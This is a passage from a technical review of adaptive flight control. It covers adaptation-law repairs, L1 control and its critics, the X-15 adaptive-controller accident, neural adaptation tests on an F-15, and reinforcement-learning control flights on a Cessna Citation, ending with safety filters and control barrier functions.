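Karl Johan Åström replied in 1983 that the gains adaptation settles on depend on the frequency of the command. For a pure sine wave of frequency ω, the output matches the reference model exactly when the feedback gain is (548 + 28ω²)/458 and the gain on the command is 3·(259 − ω²)/458. At 1 radian per second the feedback gain is 1.26, close to the intended value. It rises to 5.1 at 8 radians per second and 17.0 at 16.1, where the gain on the command is zero. Rohrs had chosen this last frequency, at which a perfect match puts the loop on the edge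 of instability. The constant part of the command made matters worse, since no pair of gains matches the model at both frequencies.

Brian Anderson and seven co-authors gave a more general answer in a 1986 book. If adaptation is slow, one can average its effect over many cycles of the command. Adaptation then moves the gains in the right direction on average if most of the signal's energy is at frequencies where a change of gain reaches the output less than a quarter of a cycle late. In Rohrs' plant, with a feedback gain of 1, the delay is that short only below 4.7 radians per second.

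These replies explain the instability and show how to avoid it in normal operation, by adapting slowly and keeping fast signals out of the adaptation law. Both remedies are harder to apply after a sudden failure, because adaptation has to be fast and the abrupt motion contains high frequencies.

### Repairs to the adaptation law

Even a gust can invalidate the original proof, because a disturbance d adds 2·e·d to dV/dt. If |d| never exceeds D, V still falls whenever |e| is larger than D/2. When the error is smaller, V can rise, and θ can then drift without limit, which is one cause of bursting.

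A dead zone switches adaptation off while |e| is below D/2. With disturbances of up to 4 degrees per second squared, the dead zone would cover errors of up to 2 degrees per second. The designer has to know D, and the controller no longer corrects errors inside the zone.

Leakage, also called σ-modification, adds a term −γσθ to the adaptation law, so the gain decays towards zero when nothing drives it. This guarantees ultimate boundedness without knowing D, but no longer guarantees that the error converges to zero. It also erases what the controller has learned. If the gain decays at 10% per second in quiet flight, the damaged aircraft's gain falls from 0.6 to its stability limit of 0.2 in about 11 seconds. A variant multiplies the leakage by the size of the error, so the gain decays more slowly when tracking is good. Projection, described earlier, avoids this decay but requires a known range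 for the gain.

Nguyen proposes a damping term that grows with excitation, and proves that the ideal loop has a phase margin of at least 90 degrees in the limit of very fast adaptation with the term at full strength. But for a system with one state, the same equations imply that a constant mismatch still leaves half the steady error it would cause without adaptation. A weaker damping term leaves less error, but moves the design back towards ordinary fast adaptation.

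### L1 adaptive control and its critics

L1 adaptive control keeps adaptation fast and filters its output. Write the plant as

dx/dt = −a_m·x + G·(u + w)

where w stands for everything the model gets wrong, including the effect of a failure. A predictor runs alongside the plant, and a fast estimator adjusts ŵ until the two agree. For a zero command, the controller applies −ŵ after passing it through a low-pass filter of bandwidth ω. The actuator therefore receives only the slower part of the correction.

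The stability condition limits how much the filter may leave uncorrected. If w changes by at most L for each unit change in x, then L times the L1 norm of

G·s/((s + a_m)(s + ω))

must be below 1. The L1 norm is the accumulated absolute value of the response to a brief impulse, and it gives the method its name. For a_m = 2, G = 1 and L = 2, the condition holds for any ω above 1 radian per second. The designer can then keep ω low enough to avoid exciting the actuator's lag. Under these conditions, the theory bounds the transient as well as the eventual error. Nguyen points out that the filter has a cost too, since the plant no longer follows the original reference model.

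Critics question how adaptive the result is. If the estimator is very fast, ŵ equals w, and substituting this into the filter equation gives

u = −(ω/G)·(x + a_m·∫x dt)

Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley argued in 2014 that this is an ordinary proportional-integral controller with fixed gains, and their objection seems right for this basic version. The controller is also the continuous-time form of the INDI law from the previous section, with 1/ω corresponding to the sampling interval. Engineers can compute the margins of a fixed linear controller, so the resemblance to one may help with certification. But it also means that the guarantee comes from robust control of a known family of plants, and that the controller need not learn anything lasting about the damage.

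*L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) lists flights of L1 controllers on a 5.5%-scale NASA transport aircraft, a Learjet and several drones, and extends the method to systems with random motion.

### A bound on the whole distribution of states

An ordinary stability proof follows one trajectory. L1-DRAC instead describes the plant by a stochastic differential equation, which gives a probability distribution over states at each moment. An additional L1-type controller keeps the real plant's distribution close to that of the known nominal model under the controller designed for it. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions stays below a radius ρ at every time from the start.

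The Wasserstein distance of order 2 between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Suppose the bound ρ on this distance is 1 degree per second, the nominal aircraft's pitch rate never exceeds 10 degrees per second, and the wing breaks at 20. To break the wing, the real aircraft's pitch rate would have to differ from the nominal one by at least 10 degrees per second. Since the mean squared difference is at most 1, the probability of this at any given moment is at most 1/100.

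The probability of breaking the wing at some point during the flight can be higher than the probability at any single moment, because different trajectories may cross the limit at different times. A bound on the distribution at each moment does not limit the probability over the whole flight. The bound does cover the transient, the period that matters after a failure, and it gives a planner a margin to leave around obstacles.

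Gahlawat and colleagues aim to avoid the common assumptions that disturbances have a fixed maximum size, which excludes Brownian motion, and that the uncertainty has a known parametric form. Their guarantee still requires a known nominal model, a controller that works on that model, and a true plant whose randomness fits the stochastic equation. It also requires some limit on the nominal model's error, because no controller can keep an unstable aircraft near its nominal path once G is zero. A designer would therefore have to show that the model of the healthy aircraft is close enough to the damaged aircraft before relying on a value of ρ.

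### What the proofs take as known

The assumptions of the other proofs are easier to state one by one. Each is reasonable for some failures and false for others:

- The sign of the effectiveness. The law for dθ/dt contains sign(G). With the wrong sign, the two terms that should cancel add up instead. As with INDI, a reversed control breaks this assumption.
- Matched uncertainty. Everything unknown has to enter through the same channel as the input, so that some input could cancel it. This always holds for the one-state aircraft. It fails if damage to the wing changes how the angle of attack evolves, because the elevator has little direct effect on lift.
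- A bound on the parameters. The basic proof of stability does not need one, but projection, the L1 condition and any calculation of the peak error do.
- Enough control authority. With a = 1 and at most 25 degrees of elevator, no controller can stop a pitch rate above 25·G. This is 125 degrees per second for G = 5, but only 25 after a 95% loss of effectiveness.
- A constant plant after the failure, and no unmodelled lag in the loop. If the damage keeps getting worse, V can keep rising.

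### The X-15 accident

The MH-96, the adaptive controller on the third X-15, predates most of this theory. It had no proof of stability and did not estimate the aircraft's parameters. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), a high enough feedback gain makes the aircraft follow a reference model closely, so a device called the gain changer raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a set amplitude.

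The method suited an aircraft whose control surfaces had almost no effect at the top of its flight and became powerful within a minute or so of re-entry. The system flew 65 times, and NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. But the gain often drifted above or below the critical value. Large, slow commands could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation that the gain changer relied on, so the gain rose too far. An unstable oscillation then grew until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, after which it sustained itself. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so saturation in one axis could remove control in the other. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

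On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance began on an X-15 one minute after launch and lasted nearly three minutes. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace it to arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment. The aircraft drifted in heading and entered a spin, then came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later its adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and the pilot, Michael Adams, died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

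In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They built a nonlinear simulation of the X-15 and reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions. They modelled the electrical disturbance by making the right-hand tail surface 80% less effective 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and entered a spinning dive, and the adaptive gain began to oscillate. Unlike in the real flight, the wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive and the aircraft never came out of the spin.

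They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that combines a fixed baseline, designed at ten points along the flight path, with an adaptive law much like the one above. The law uses the sign of the effectiveness, a bound on the parameters and the known limits of the actuators. When a surface reaches its stop, the controller calculates how much of the tracking error is due to saturation and adapts only to the rest. After the same 80% loss, this controller completed the simulated flight and did about as well as it had without a failure, though the actuators spent long periods at or near their limits.

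The result is encouraging, but the comparison does not show how much adaptation contributed, because the new controller also measured more states, accounted for coupling between axes and had a better baseline with integral action. Dydek and colleagues report no run with the baseline alone. Their description of the actuators includes a position limit but no speed limit, although the real surfaces were moving at their maximum speed in the final oscillation.

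*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) explains the accident differently from the 2008 study. It uses reconstructed flight data, whereas the 2008 study relied mainly on the radio transcript, and it attributes the loss to electrical, control and instrument failures and a badly designed interface between the pilot and the aircraft. In the related account by Barshi and colleagues, the pilot had no reliable control during the disturbance. His main attitude display had two modes, and he seems to have mistaken one for the other. Ground controllers kept telling him that he was on course despite signs of malfunction. An early abort would very likely have saved the flight, and the final oscillation would probably not have occurred if the pilot had disengaged the MH-96 when he changed to manual control.

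A reconstruction can show that a proposed cause is sufficient to produce similar behaviour in a model, but not that it was the real cause, because a different fault might produce the same path. The 2008 study goes too far in concluding that, with modern controllers, every X-15 flight would have ended safely. If the main problem was disturbed electronics and misleading instruments, a better adaptation law running on the same electronics might not have helped. A later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more cautious and describes how events "might have led" to the crash.

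The evidence against the MH-96 itself is stronger, because NASA had recorded the same kind of oscillation in flight. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the structural loads from this oscillation.

### Neural adaptation on an F-15

In NASA's tests on a modified F-15, pilots could compare the same aircraft with adaptation on and off. In 2006, engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces, at its normal position or at 2 or 4 degrees from it. This halved the stick's effect on pitch and made the aircraft roll whenever the pilot tried to pitch it. A small neural network added corrections to a fixed controller based on dynamic inversion. According to *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, a Lyapunov proof shows that the tracking error and the network's weights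 stay bounded under this design.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that two pilots each gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 for precise formation flying on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10.

| Stabilator | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At normal position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
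| At normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation made the aircraft more responsive in pitch, and in one case it reduced the unwanted roll by 30%. But pilot B had pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which a pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft oscillating. These oscillations account for both ratings of 7. The flights don't contradict the proof, because such oscillations are bounded.

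The dead zones, a standard repair, were part of the cause. The engineers had set them at 120% of the errors seen in simulated flights of the healthy aircraft, so that the network would not react to small errors. The roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation, so one weight remained at −0.15, although −0.5 would have restored a normal roll response in the engineers' linear model.

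The pilots adapted as well. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 on a later flight with the same failure. The pilots had unconsciously begun moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This also correlated pitch and roll movements, which may have affected what the network learned.

Burken and colleagues found another fault in the design. The network took as an input the output of the fixed feedback controller, which depended on the same tracking errors that drove the learning. The weight on this input therefore tended to grow in one direction and acted like a rising feedback gain. The network's computer also added a delay of four or five steps at 80 steps a second, or 50 to 63 milliseconds. As in the worked example with actuator lag, the combination of high gain and delay caused oscillations, which made the weight grow further.

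The redesign removed that input and replaced the separate dead zones with one per axis, set at 2 degrees per second for roll. It also slowed learning during large manoeuvres and added a decay term that pulls the weights towards zero. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, the average rating for precise tracking was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first network and 3 with the new one. When pilots banked the aircraft from side to side, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, similar or worse with the first network, and 7 with the new one.

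Burken and colleagues caution that definitive ratings would need more data. Two pilots made the 2006 ratings, and each average seems to come from only two or three of them. In a different test, engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its forward control surfaces moved, and even the first network improved pitch control significantly.

The F-15 results are better evidence about how adaptation affects handling than about whether it can save an aircraft. The pilots could fly with the frozen stabilator without adaptation, and the engineers had practised the failure in simulation. The flights therefore don't show whether the network would have learned in time after a failure that the fixed controller could not survive.

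## Learning a control policy from an incremental model

On the F-15, the neural network corrected a controller that engineers had designed. Reinforcement learning can instead find the whole control rule, called a policy, from a cost function that the engineer specifies. Incremental dynamic programming does this in flight, using an incremental model that RLS keeps up to date. The aim is a controller that needs no prior model of either the healthy or the damaged aircraft.

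### From a cost to a policy

For the one-state aircraft, a suitable cost at each sample is

c = Q·q² + R·δ²

where the weights Q and R set how undesirable pitch rate and elevator deflection are. Minimising this cost one sample at a time would be short-sighted, because a deflection now also affects the pitch rate later. The value function V(q) therefore adds up all future costs from a given pitch rate under a given policy. It multiplies the cost k samples ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the adaptation gain of the previous section). The sum obeys the Bellman equation:

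V(q(k)) = c(k) + γ·V(q(k+1))

Policy iteration alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation solves the Bellman equation for the current policy. Policy improvement then picks, in each state, the input that minimises the immediate cost plus γ times the value of the next state.

At 100 samples a second, the aircraft with an intact elevator follows q(k+1) = 1.01·q(k) + 0.2·δ(k). Let Q = R = 1 and γ = 0.7, and start with the policy δ = −0.15·q, which multiplies the pitch rate by 0.98 at every sample. For a linear plant and a quadratic cost, the value function is also quadratic, V = S·q². The Bellman equation becomes S = 1 + 0.15² + 0.7·0.98²·S, which gives S = 3.12. The improvement step then minimises

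q² + δ² + 0.7·3.12·(1.01q + 0.2δ)²

and the answer is δ = −0.41·q. A second round gives S = 2.94 and a gain of 0.38, and further rounds hardly change either number.

### The incremental algorithm

Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, describe incremental approximate dynamic programming (iADP), which performs these steps with an estimated model. With x, u, u₀ and Δ as before, the algorithm has four steps:

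1. RLS updates the estimates in the incremental model Δx(k+1) ≈ F̂·Δx(k) + Ĝ·Δu(k). Here F̂ and Ĝ describe the effect over one sample, so for the intact aircraft they should be 1.01 and 0.2.
2. The model predicts the next state as x + F̂·Δx + Ĝ·Δu.
3. The algorithm assumes that V = xᵀSx, where S is called the kernel matrix. It fits S by least squares, so that over a window of samples xᵀSx matches the measured cost plus γ times the old estimate of the value at the predicted next state.
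4. The controller changes its input by the amount that minimises the predicted cost:

Δu = −(R + γĜᵀSĜ)⁻¹ · (R·u₀ + γĜᵀS·x + γĜᵀSF̂·Δx)

Suppose the aircraft holds a steady pitch rate q of 10 degrees per second with the elevator at −0.5 degrees. With S = 2.94, the formula gives a change of −3.34 degrees. The new deflection is −3.84 degrees, which the policy δ = −0.384·q also gives. To follow a changing command, the algorithm adds the command to the state and includes the tracking error in the cost function.

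With R set to zero, this control law closely resembles INDI. In the one-state case, S and γ cancel and the formula becomes Δu = −(x + F̂·Δx)/Ĝ. As with INDI, the controller overcorrects if Ĝ is too small. A positive R limits this overcorrection, but it also penalises the total deflection, so the controller can no longer remove a lasting error as INDI does. If cancelling a constant force takes half a degree of elevator, the example controller settles at a pitch rate of about 1.4 degrees per second instead of zero.

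Fitting S also needs excitation, because S has three unknown numbers when the system has two states and ten when it has four. The S found by least squares may not be positive definite, in which case some nonzero states have a zero or negative cost. The formula can then return an input that increases the predicted cost.

### When a correct model makes control worse

If the elevator tears and its effect per sample drops from 0.2 to 0.05, the aircraft is stable with any gain from 0.2 to about 40, so the learned gain of 0.38 still works. But if RLS then finds the new effectiveness exactly and policy iteration runs to convergence, the gain falls to 0.12 and the pitch rate doubles every 1.8 seconds.

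At γ = 0.7, the optimal policy fails to stabilise the damaged aircraft because of the discount factor, not an estimation error. Moving the weaker elevator takes longer to reduce later costs by as much as the movement adds, and a cost five samples ahead counts for only 17% of its full value. The discount factor has to exceed 0.79 for the optimal policy to stabilise the damaged aircraft, but only 0.20 for the healthy one. At γ = 0.95, the optimal gain after the tear is 0.71, which stabilises the aircraft.

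A larger weight on the pitch rate can have the same effect. The nominal settings for the Citation's pitch controller were γ = 0.4 and a weight on tracking error 50 times the weight on elevator deflection. At γ = 0.4, 99% of the discount weight falls on the first five samples. With these settings and 100 samples a second, the example aircraft would stay stable after the tear. At 1,000 samples a second, it would become slightly unstable, because five samples then cover a tenth as much time. An engineer who tunes γ on the healthy aircraft would not notice the problem.

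### Actor-critic variants

A quadratic value function may be too simple for a strongly nonlinear aircraft. Incremental heuristic dynamic programming (IHDP) replaces it with a small neural network, the critic, and replaces the formula for Δu with a second network, the actor, which outputs the control input. Incremental dual heuristic programming (IDHP) differs mainly in its critic, which estimates the slope of the value function with respect to the state. Updating the actor requires this slope.

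In both variants, the incremental model connects the critic to the actor. The actor's weights move in a direction that depends on

2R·u + γ·(slope of V̂)·Ĝ

so if Ĝ has the wrong sign, the second term pushes the policy the wrong way. A neural network also needs more computation and more data than a quadratic function, which is partly why Konatala and colleagues chose iADP for their flights.

### A proof for incremental policy iteration

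In *Incremental Policy Iteration for Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Performance Guarantees*, Meng, Wang and Zhao (2025) study an algorithm much like iADP. They set out to prove that its value function ends up close to the true optimum, and that enough rounds of improvement produce a stable policy even from an unstable initial one. The second result would be useful after a failure, when the old policy may no longer stabilise the aircraft.

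The bound on the difference between the optimal value for the model and for the plant is

γ·L·ε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the largest error in predicting one step ahead, and L is the most that the cost of one sample can change per unit change in the state. The bound is about 2.3·L·ε at γ = 0.7 and 99·L·ε at γ = 0.99.

The derivation applies the same inputs to the plant and the model and assumes that their states never differ by more than ε. But ε is the error of a single step, and errors accumulate. If the dynamics multiply an existing difference by M at each step, the correct factor in place of γ/(1−γ) is

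γ / ((1 − γ)·(1 − γM))

as long as γM is below 1. For the example aircraft, where M = 1.01, this gives 8 at γ = 0.7 and 990,000 at γ = 0.99. In Meng and colleagues' own simulation, the plant used for training multiplies small deviations by about 2.6 per step in its most unstable direction. With their γ of 0.7, γM is above 1, so this argument gives no finite bound at all.

The proof also assumes that ε is bounded, and supports this with a lemma about RLS. According to the lemma, the estimation error stays below a function that shrinks to zero over time and depends only on how fast the plant's coefficients can change. The lemma has no excitation condition, but RLS cannot detect a torn elevator without excitation. The lemma fails even for a plant that never changes. The function would then be zero from the start, so the estimate would have to be exact whatever the initial guess.

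ε can still be tiny in quiet flight, because it contains the coefficient errors multiplied by the changes in state and input. It grows when the controller starts to move the elevator, which is when the prediction matters. A small ε measured before a manoeuvre is therefore little evidence that ε will be small during it.

The stability theorem has a further gap, because the last step of its proof bounds the trajectory of the learned model, whereas the theorem is about the real plant. The theorem also requires γ to exceed a threshold that depends on the plant. The torn elevator shows that damage can raise such a threshold above a value of γ that suited the healthy aircraft, while the bound on the value error favours a small γ.

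Meng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated plant with two states. They trained a policy on one version of the plant, then used it to control a second version in which the input was a fifth as effective and disturbances acted on the state. The policy kept learning and stabilised the second plant, while a conventional method that used neural networks trained on the first plant did not stabilise it.

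The second plant had an 80% loss of effectiveness, but it was also easier to control than the first. Without control, small deviations in it neither grow nor shrink to first order. The optimal policy for the first plant, u = 0.85·x₁ + 2.31·x₂, would also stabilise the second one near the target without further learning. The comparison therefore does not show that online learning was necessary. Running the trained policy with learning switched off would have tested this directly.

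### A proof for actor-critic learning

Li and van Kampen analyse IHDP with an added penalty on rapid changes in the control input. They assume that measurements are noise-free, that excitation is persistent, and that the signs of Ĝ eventually become correct. The last assumption excludes one of the most dangerous failures. They check it only in simulation, where the estimates settled with the right signs within about three seconds.

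Their theorem states that the differences between the actual network weights and locally optimal ones are ultimately bounded if the learning rates are small enough. It guarantees nothing about the aircraft's state. It assumes that the cost is bounded, which for a quadratic cost in the state practically amounts to assuming that the aircraft does not diverge.

The proof is also circular, because it bounds the weight errors using constants defined as upper bounds on three of the four sets of those errors. It treats the optimal weights as constant, although Li and van Kampen note that they vary from state to state. They acknowledge that the learning-rate limits are hard to check numerically for the controller they simulate, and that the theorem does not cover their penalty weight, which changes during learning.

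The simulations show the reason for the penalty. The vehicle was a generic model flying at 948 metres per second, and its angle of attack had to follow a sine wave with an amplitude of 10 degrees. One actor converted the angle-of-attack error into a pitch-rate command, and another converted that command into a control-surface deflection. Plain IHDP learned to follow the sine wave, but with large errors, and its actors' outputs switched back and forth between their limits. Such saturation is hard to undo because the slope of the network's output function is almost zero at the limits, so learning nearly stops.

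With a suitable penalty, the deflection stayed within 6 degrees after about 15 seconds of training, and the average change in the deflection command per sample fell from 0.28 degrees to about 0.002. But the result was sensitive to the update rate of the penalty weight on this command. At a rate of 0.0044, the average change was 0.60 degrees, twice as much as with plain IHDP. At 0.0045, a rate 2% higher, it was 0.0024 degrees, about 245 times smaller. Adding a low-pass filter to the version with the lower rate also reduced the average change to 0.0024 degrees.

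Li and van Kampen then varied the aerodynamic coefficients by up to 30%. Across seven cases, the average tracking error ranged from 0.05 degrees for the best version to 0.28 for the worst. But they had frozen the networks after 40 seconds of training, so this tests the robustness of a fixed controller and not how it would relearn after a change.

*Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* tries to improve convergence by adding the predicted value of the next state to the actor's cost, with an adjustable weight. The critic's output serves as a candidate Lyapunov function, and the extra term penalises increases in it without ruling them out. In simulations of the same vehicle, this slightly reduced the tracking error, but the critic's output still rose during the first seconds of learning, which a true Lyapunov function would not do.

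### Flights on a Cessna Citation

Konatala and colleagues tested iADP on a Cessna Citation II, a business jet that Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre operate as a research aircraft. They believe this was the first flight of an online reinforcement-learning controller on an aircraft certified to the European standard for large aeroplanes. They flew 21 trials in November 2022 and August 2023, at 2,000 to 3,650 metres.

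The controller started each trial with no model of the aircraft and kept nothing from earlier trials. It controlled either pitch rate or roll rate, never both, and followed commands from a computer, not from the pilots. Because it controlled only rates, the aircraft could be left tilted after a manoeuvre even when tracking was good.

Ten trials used sequential learning. In the first successful one, the elevator stepped in alternating directions for 20 seconds, without feedback, while RLS fitted the model. The controller then froze the model and closed the loop for 40 seconds of training. It updated the kernel matrix only in the last five seconds of training, using data from the preceding 20 seconds, then froze the matrix too. It then followed a varying pitch-rate command for the remaining 40 seconds, with slight elevator oscillations.

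The other 11 trials used continuous learning. After 20 to 25 seconds of identification without feedback, the model, the kernel matrix and the control input kept changing together. The model ran 1,000 times a second, but the flight computer could update the kernel matrix only 20 times a second.

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, report 15 more trials from December 2023, all in roll. In six of them, the pilots changed the aircraft's configuration while the controller was learning. Together the two papers give these results:

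| Trials | Axis | Flown | Met the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential learning, 2022 and August 2023 | Pitch | 7 | 5 |
| Sequential learning, 2022 and August 2023 | Roll | 3 | 0 |
| Continuous learning, August 2023 | Pitch | 3 | 3 |
| Continuous learning, August 2023 | Roll | 8 | 8 |
| December 2023, configuration set beforehand | Roll | 9 | 9 |
| December 2023, configuration changed during learning | Roll | 6 | 4 |

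The specification required the aircraft to follow the commanded rates but gave no numerical limit on the error. One of the successful pitch trials had an oscillatory response and another had a high prediction error, so meeting the specification is a fairly weak standard.

### The wrong-sign elevator

In two of the first five pitch trials, the controller took the aircraft out of normal flight. RLS had estimated the elevator's effectiveness with the wrong sign, and the controller had frozen that estimate at the end of the identification phase. The controller first moved the elevator in the wrong direction, and the kernel matrix stopped being positive definite.

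In the one-state example, a sign error of this kind turns a gain of 0.38 into −0.38. The pitch rate then doubles every 0.08 seconds, compared with every 0.7 seconds if the elevator does nothing. The Citation is naturally stable in pitch and would react less violently, but the elevator would still push in the direction of a pitch deviation instead of against it.

Konatala and colleagues suspect sensor noise and signal delays. The model was sensitive to noise at 1,000 samples a second. The gyroscope signal arrived about 15 milliseconds late and the elevator-position signal less than one millisecond late, so the model paired each elevator movement with a pitch-rate change from about 15 samples earlier. The angle-of-attack signal was later still, by about 100 milliseconds.

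The timing of the freeze may have made matters worse. The later paper gives a nominal forgetting factor of 0.99593 for pitch, which corresponds to a memory of a quarter of a second at this sampling rate. If the 2022 flights used a similar value, the frozen model depended almost entirely on the last second of a 20-second manoeuvre. Any noise or lack of excitation in that second would have affected the rest of the trial. Konatala and colleagues found that when the model was frozen was critical.

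One proposal is to run the model at a lower rate or penalise estimates with the wrong sign. A sign penalty would probably have helped in these trials, since the engineers knew the sign of the elevator's effect. But it would do harm if damage had actually reversed a control.

These failures also weaken the paper's claim that a model-free controller can tolerate sensor signals of the wrong sign and would fail only after a complete sensor breakdown. Ordinary noise and delay seem to have been enough to cause failure in the two failed trials.

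### Departures from level flight

Roll was harder because the Citation has an unstable spiral mode, in which a slight bank slowly increases unless corrected. While identifying the model, the controller has to let the aircraft drift, so a longer identification phase leaves a larger error to correct.

All three roll trials with sequential learning failed. In the 2022 trials, the step sequence moved the aircraft more to one side than the other, and the aircraft left level flight before the controller's parameters converged. The engineers replaced the sequence with doublets (equal pulses in opposite directions) and shortened both learning phases. In the next trial, the aircraft was still level after identification and the model predicted well. But the training phase was too short, so the controller froze its parameters before they converged, and the aircraft again steered away from level flight.

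Continuous learning avoided this problem because the controller could keep correcting both its model and its policy. The effectiveness estimates still varied a lot, but the aircraft followed its commands in all 11 trials. The model's memory in roll was only about a fifth of a second, so a bad estimate could not last long once the controls were moving.

The flights are encouraging but are not a clean comparison of the two methods, because the continuous trials came later, after the engineers had changed the identification signals and gained experience with the aircraft. Sequential learning had also worked in most of the pitch trials. The clearest evidence for continuous learning comes from roll, where it succeeded on the same day that the last sequential trial failed.

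To be useful in an emergency, a controller using either method would have to be learning already when the failure occurred. The unstable example aircraft's wing breaks 2.8 seconds after the elevator tears, and the Citation needed at least 20 seconds of mostly undisturbed flight before the learned controller took over.

### The model watchdog

During the flights, a program the team called a watchdog showed the incremental model's predicted states alongside the measured ones. Engineers watched these on one laptop and could disengage or reset the controller from another; the watchdog did not switch anything off itself.

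Prediction error did not reliably indicate control performance. One pitch trial met the specification despite a high prediction error, while the August roll trial failed despite good predictions. The short sampling interval partly explains this. If the example aircraft's elevator moves at 10 degrees per second, it moves 0.01 degrees in one millisecond, which changes the predicted pitch rate by 0.0002 degrees per second. Reversing the sign of Ĝ changes the prediction by only 0.0004 degrees per second, far less than a gyroscope noise of 0.1. A model can therefore match the measurements closely even when its estimate of the elevator's effect has the wrong sign.

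Predicting further ahead would make a sign error easier to see, because the elevator's effect accumulates. Konatala and colleagues also suggest monitoring the RLS covariance and the kernel matrix. In the two wrong-sign trials, checking whether the kernel matrix was positive definite could have warned the engineers before the assessment phase. But a bad policy can still have a kernel matrix that passes this check. In the one-state example, reversing the sign of Ĝ leaves S unchanged.

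### Changing the aircraft

In August 2023, the team flew five roll trials to test adaptation to different configurations: two in the normal configuration, one with the landing gear down, and two with the flaps extended to 15 and 40 degrees. The controller followed its commands in all five, with some oscillation at 40 degrees. But the pilots changed the configuration and trimmed the aircraft before they engaged the controller, which then learned from scratch. The flights therefore show that the controller can learn to fly the aircraft in several slightly different configurations with the same settings, but not that it can adapt when the configuration changes while it is engaged.

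Konatala and colleagues compared the learned parameters across the trials. Relative to the first normal flight, the kernel matrix changed most with the flaps at 40 degrees, while the tracking error differed least between the two normal flights. They interpret the change in the kernel matrix as a sign that the policy had adapted. However, only one configuration was repeated, so it is hard to say how much the parameters vary by chance, and the effectiveness estimates varied too much to compare with much confidence.

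The December flights are more relevant to a sudden failure. The controller kept following its roll command when the pilots lowered and raised the landing gear, and in all three trials in which they extended the flaps to 15 degrees and retracted them. In the trial that Konatala and colleagues show in detail, the pilots extended the flaps at about 60 seconds and retracted them at 100, with no visible effect on tracking.

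Both trials that continued to 40 degrees failed. The paper lists these failures in its table without explaining them, and it counts the adaptability requirement as met on the basis of the 15-degree trial. The controller had worked in August and December when the flaps were already at 40 degrees before it engaged, so the problem was probably the transition. Loss of speed is one possible cause. Extended flaps slow the aircraft, the Citation has no automatic throttle, and the paper says the controller cannot handle large changes in speed and altitude.

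The team had partly addressed changes in speed by adjusting the weight on tracking error according to airspeed and air density. This made the tracking error more consistent in simulations between 85 and 105 metres per second. But the adjustment relies on how the healthy aircraft's control response varies with speed, so it brought back some of the prior knowledge that a model-free controller is meant to avoid.

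Four of the 15 design requirements in the later paper were not tested: fault tolerance, behaviour in turbulence, the detailed quality of the response, and handling qualities. No trial introduced a component failure. An earlier simulation of an F-16 had tested iADP after a control-surface failure. A flap extension is milder than such a failure because the aircraft remains symmetrical and all its controls keep working. The robustness simulations for the Citation were milder still. A genetic algorithm searched for the combination of errors that made tracking worst, and the engineers retuned the controller for that combination. But the search allowed errors of at most 10% in aerodynamic control effectiveness, whereas the torn elevator loses 75%.

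## Staying within limits while the model is still wrong

After a failure, a damaged aircraft may not have time for its controller to finish learning, so something else has to keep the aircraft within its limits in the meantime. This is usually a safety filter, which checks each command against a model and changes the command only if it would lead to a violation, but the failure makes the filter's model wrong too.

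### Safe sets and filters

Suppose a vehicle is driving at speed v towards an obstacle at distance D, and its brakes can slow it by at most b metres per second squared. The stated limit is D ≥ 0. A vehicle doing 20 m/s one metre from the obstacle still respects this limit, but it is certain to crash. The safe set contains only the states from which the vehicle can respect the limit for all future time, which here means

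D ≥ v²/(2b)

With b = 8, a vehicle at 20 m/s needs 25 metres.

A safe controller makes this set forward invariant, so that no trajectory leaves it. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, describe the set by a function h of the state that is positive inside it, zero on its boundary and negative outside. This h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, at least one available input achieves

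dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The state may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly, and on the boundary h may not fall at all.

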